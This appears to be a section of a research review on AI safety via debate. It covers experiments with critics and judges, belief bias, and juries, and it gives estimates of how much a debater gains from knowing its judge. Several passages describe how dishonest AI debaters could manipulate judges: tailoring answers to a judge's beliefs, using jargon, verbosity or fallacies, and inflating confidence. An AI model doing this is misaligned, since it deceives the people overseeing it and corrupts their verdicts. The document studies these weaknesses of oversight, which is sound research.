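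Rebuttals rarely changed the judge's verdict. In the successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time when it saw only the solution and the critic's opening speech.

Elasky and colleagues later added competition mathematics, and debate then helped in five of eight combinations of models and subject. They also found that judges relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop occurs because critics are more likely to be wrong on hard problems, but Elasky and colleagues still suspect that judges often simply adopted the critic's view. If so, a judge can go through the steps of checking, as this one did in nearly every reviewed debate, without reaching an independent verdict.

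One of the mathematics results also depends on what debate is compared with. With the gpt-oss models, debate scored 0.75 and consultancy 0.68, but the judge also scored 0.75 when it saw only the solution. Debate beat consultancy there because the consultant's extra arguments lowered the judge's score.

Julian Michael objected in a comment that this was "a scaffolded grader", not adversarial debate. Nobody had rewarded this critic for fooling the judge, so the experiments show how well a judge uses advice from a mostly sincere critic, not how it would cope with a critic like Wells and colleagues'.

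Elasky and colleagues replied that they want to train debaters both on the usual zero-sum game and on one that gives no reward when the two sides agree and penalizes both if they agree on a wrong answer. The second game would partly address the problem Wells and colleagues diagnosed. If the reward for winning a dispute equals the penalty for losing it, a critic facing a correct solution gains by attacking it only if it expects to win more than half the time. But a judge that gives way to harsh language more than half the time would still reward the attack.

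### What makes knowledge of the subject pay

A critic benefits from finding a real error only to the extent that real errors win more often than bluffs. Suppose, hypothetically, that a genuine counterexample wins 90% of the time. If the judge checks counterexamples carefully, a bluff might win 10% of the time, so finding a real one raises the critic's chance of winning by 80 percentage points. If the judge takes the critic's word, a bluff might win 80% of the time, and finding a real one adds only 10 points. The critic then has little reason to learn the mathematics needed to find real errors, even though finding them is just as hard with either judge.

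The task determines how little the judge needs to check. If the critic points to an input that makes a program fail or a wrong square in a puzzle, the judge can examine that one thing, whereas the critic could object to almost any solution by calling its proof incomplete. The task also has to be hard enough for the proposer to make real mistakes, since otherwise an honest critic has little to report.

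A proposer benefits from subject knowledge when correct solutions win more often than wrong ones and it is able to find them. Both conditions held for Wells and colleagues' proposer, even while the judge was rejecting many correct solutions. Zhou's model could make its errors more convincing much more easily than it could become more accurate, since even rewarding it for correct answers raised its accuracy by only three points.

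In programming, a judge can also check claims by running code, but the judges in these tests only read the programs. A judge that ran the proposer's formula would see that it gives six for the three-point line. By simulating a few thousand random walks, it would also see that the true average is five, whatever either debater had told it.

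## Little-known facts argued before people with prior beliefs

A program can show that an answer is wrong whatever the judge thought beforehand. Most disputes can't be checked this way, and people then tend to rely on what they already believe. One form of this, which psychologists call belief bias, is rating an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's beliefs instead of whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Many people accept "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers", although the same reasoning would prove that horses are flowers. They are more likely to reject "all mammals can walk, whales are mammals, so whales can walk", although its conclusion follows from its premises.

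The human judges in the physics and reading experiments had few prior beliefs that could bias them, but people who supervise AI systems on real questions will often start with an opinion. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

Irving and colleagues saw a particular danger for debate, which follows a single line of dispute and so may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. Suppose two debaters disagree about why an airline stopped flying supersonic passenger jets. If the judge believes that nobody ever built such a jet, neither debater has a reason to argue otherwise.

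Irving and colleagues expected optimal debaters to try to influence the judge's belief bias, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise. Either way, the debater has to know something about the judge. An honest debater who knows that the judge doubts the jets existed can begin by proving that they did, while a dishonest one can build on the doubt. An honest debater might even gain by upsetting the judge, because Irving and colleagues cite research, which they call somewhat counterintuitive, in which strong negative emotions made people less prone to belief bias.

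### Debates about science and technology

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported experiments with 507 people whose beliefs they had recorded before any argument began. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. Each topic had a true and a false general claim, and ten pairs of narrower claims consistent with them. For supersonic aircraft, the general question was whether anyone had built a reliable one. One narrower pair concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market, and the false one was that the country paid for exploratory research and then lost interest.

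Each participant chose a general claim and a narrower one, read a debate about the narrower one, and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three speeches of at most 100 words. In the consultancies, the consultant argued for either the true or the false claim. The debaters did not know what the participants believed and had not been trained to win debates. The results therefore show what debate achieves without tailoring to the judge, but not what debaters would learn if they were rewarded for winning over such judges.

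| Condition | Judge's general belief | Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the debates, 19 people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 moved the other way. In the consultancies, 16 people moved to the right answer and 18 moved away from it. The consultant also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, although they were no more accurate than before.

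There is stronger evidence that debate improved judges' accuracy than that it brought them above chance. After the debates, 53 of the 92 judges were right, and random guessing would produce a result at least that good about one time in eleven. The debate group also happened to start lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues asked a separate group about a different narrow claim from the one debated, and 58.4% were right, which was not significantly better than chance.

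One rule probably made lying harder. Each debater had to argue in line with the general claim on its side, so that the two could not drift towards the same position in different words. This ruled out the kind of ambiguity that liars had used in the iceberg debates, but it also forced the liar to defend a large falsehood. In the debate about American policy, the honest debater brought up Concorde, and its opponent had to maintain that reliable supersonic passenger aircraft did not exist. A liar with more freedom could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only the effect of the ban. The honest debater's case was weak on that point, because it dated the ban to 1973 and Concorde's first commercial service to 1976. Carro and colleagues wrote the claims themselves, and no experts checked them.

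Debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. Judges given no instruction about what to believe were usually right before the debate. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges a true or false general belief in their instructions. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60%, but it pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had received. When that belief was false, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%.

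This looks like belief bias, but the judges may partly have been following instructions. They were told to answer from the assigned perspective and also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and a model may favour the first instruction when the two conflict. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. That would explain why AI judges gained more from debates about stories they could not read.

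### What a judge's belief is worth to a debater

The topics in these experiments are far from the marketing end of Shah's spectrum, but the judge's belief still had a large effect on who won. After the debate, 70% of judges with the true general belief chose the true claim, while 56% of those with the false belief chose the false claim.

These figures allow a rough estimate of V, the value of judge knowledge. Suppose a debater can defend either claim, its opponent takes the other, and half of the judges hold each general belief. A debater who knows only the subject does best by always telling the truth, and wins

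(70.2 + 44.4) / 2 ≈ 57%

of its debates. A debater who also knows what each judge believes can tell the truth to those with the true belief and the falsehood to those with the false one. It then wins

(70.2 + 55.6) / 2 ≈ 63%

V is about six percentage points, and the whole gain comes from verdicts that the facts don't support. The debater gets it by choosing the answer that the judge is inclined to accept, without adapting its arguments. If it could also adapt them, V would presumably be higher. But the estimate depends on 25 of 45 judges having sided with the falsehood. If slightly fewer than half of such judges did so in a larger sample, the truth would be the better choice before every judge, and the gain from choosing the answer would disappear.

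### Contested claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used judges who had lived through the COVID-19 pandemic. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. In the debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued for each claim and another argued against it, both citing sources, and the judge could question them between rounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

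The two groups of judges started out almost equally accurate in the debates, at 64% for the mainstream group and 62% for the sceptics. A debater who knew only a judge's group would have known very little about whether that judge was right on a given claim. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the corresponding figures were 62% and 20%, because the narrower claims followed from the general ones by design. Real people's specific beliefs may follow less closely from their general ones. If so, a debater would need fairly detailed knowledge of a person to benefit from choosing its answer to suit them.

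Many of the judges also changed their minds readily. A consultant succeeded 75% of the time when it argued for the truth to someone who had started out wrong, and about half the time when it argued for a falsehood to someone who had started out right. An opponent mainly helped judges keep correct answers. Mainstream judges moved from right to wrong in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies. For sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller and not statistically significant.

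Rahman and colleagues also came close to directly testing how debaters' knowledge of the judge affects the judge's accuracy. They gave AI judges personas that matched the human participants in age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters could read the judge's persona and 77.3% when they couldn't.

The difference could be this small even if V is large for each debater, because both received the information and their gains could cancel out. Giving the persona to only one debater would measure V much more directly. These debaters were also untrained, and a prompt that describes a judge may bring out far less tailoring than thousands of rewarded debates would.

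### Rhetoric that needs no knowledge of the person

A debater can write at length or use impressive vocabulary without knowing anything about an individual judge. Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested four such strategies in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using detective stories with known culprits. In one story, a school's star quarterback disappears, and the debaters dispute whether his mother is responsible or he staged it himself. For each story, the researchers generated an ordinary debate between two AI models, then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use one of the strategies. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and an innocent suspect in the other half. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

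| Strategy | What the debater did | Shift towards that side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning the judge to information presented early | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legalistic language that added no reasoning | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
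| Verbosity | Argued at greater length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined effect is statistically significant, and the experiment can't show that any one strategy works or that one works better than another. The estimate for verbosity is also hard to interpret, because the longer speeches added a supporting reason as well as words. The combined figure measures the average shift in one direction. Moving the rhetoric from one side of a debate to the other would change about 17 verdicts in a hundred.

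Liu and colleagues didn't test whether an opponent could undo the effect by responding to the new rhetoric. They reused the other side's speeches from the ordinary debate, so the opponent rebutted plainer versions of its rival's arguments and never mentioned the rhetoric. The result shows that the effect can persist when the opponent's reply ignores the rhetoric.

Slight evidence suggests that pointing out the rhetoric might help. After giving their verdicts, participants said which side they thought had used a biased style of argument. The 30% who correctly identified the biased side had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people who had already decided against a debater may have been more willing to call it biased. Participants who explained their verdicts by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while those who relied on other factors,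 such as motive, were right 46% of the time. An honest opponent might therefore do better by directing the judge back to the evidence than by complaining about style, though nobody has tested either reply.

Liu and colleagues selected their debaters' speeches but did not train the debaters. They showed each rewritten debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. This selection resembles, on a small scale, training a debater on a judge's verdicts. It also suggests that a debater could test its speeches on AI models before facing people, but the experiment can't show how much this helped because it had no unselected speeches for comparison.

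### Juries

Carro and colleagues cite *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), a theoretical paper that argues diverse juries may make it harder for dishonest debaters to win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda leaves practical questions open, including whether to weight people's judgements by their confidence and whether to let them confer first.

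Majority voting helps good judges and harms bad ones. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

After the science debates, p was about 0.70 for judges who held the true general belief and about 0.44 for those who held the false one. The formula gives 79% for the first group and 42% for the second, and adding more people would widen that gap.

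Carro and colleagues observed roughly this pattern. They grouped 216 participants who had read the same debates into 72 juries of three and counted their votes afterwards, rather than convening actual juries. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the juries' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result for human judges under any of their protocols. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, so after the debate the weighting produced only two more correct verdicts out of 72.

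The average combines juries with very different accuracy. When most members held the true general belief, weighted votes were right 86% of the time after the debate, more often than a single judge with that belief. When most held the false belief, weighted votes were right 44% of the time, the same as a single judge with the false belief.

Discussing the debate in small groups didn't help people either, and their accuracy stayed at about 63%. When panels made up of copies of one AI model had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In three-judge panels of this kind that didn't need a consensus, a lone judge with the true belief gave it up in 26% of cases, while a lone judge with the false belief switched to the true one in 18%. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and personas, where the rates were 19% and 26%. Mixing AI models is only a partial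 remedy, though, because different models tend to make the same errors, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) both found.

Weighting votes by confidence could also give debaters a new incentive in training, to make the people they convince feel certain. The lone consultant showed how easily an AI system can raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. Among people who had read debates, higher confidence did go with higher accuracy, which was 61% overall and about 75% among the most confident. But those debaters had no reason to inflate confidence, whereas debaters trained on confidence-weighted votes would have one.

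### Judges the debaters cannot identify

Developers could also keep the judges' identities secret and choose new judges for every debate. A debater would then have less use for a model of any particular person. An argument that flatters a sceptic may irritate the next judge, and if the debater can't tell which of them is judging, the gains and losses partly cancel. Secrecy and rotation would not reduce the benefit of habits that work on nearly everyone.

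A jury can even make such habits more valuable. As an invented example, suppose a liar persuades each judge 40% of the time, and a trick raises this to 60% for any judge it works on.

| The trick works on | Liar's win rate with one judge | Liar's win rate with a jury of three |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 35% |
| One known person | 60% | 45% |
| Everyone | 60% | 65% |

With a single judge, both tricks are worth 20 points. With a jury, the trick that works on everyone is worth 30 points, while the trick that works on one member is worth about 10, or less if the liar doesn't know who is on the jury. Secret, varied juries would push training away from learning about individuals and towards learning about people in general. The four rhetorical strategies rely on knowledge of people in general, since Liu and colleagues used them without any information about their participants.

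Keeping the judge's beliefs secret also works less well when the judge can speak. In the COVID-19 debates, judges asked questions between rounds, and a judge who keeps asking about vaccine injuries reveals a good deal about their views. Participants in the science debates could not reveal their views this way, because they read finished transcripts. The consultant in the same study did answer questions, so it could learn about its judge in a way the debaters could not.

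People can share mistaken beliefs about facts as widely as a weakness for jargon. Carro and colleagues balanced their groups so that roughly half of the judges held each general belief, and they assigned the debaters fixed claims to defend. A debater free to choose its claims could look for ones that most people get wrong. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider this worst case crucial. A jury also gives the least protection in this case. If 80% of people would side with a falsehood after hearing both sides, and jurors vote independently, a majority of a three-person jury would accept it about 90% of the time, and a majority of a seven-person jury about 97%.
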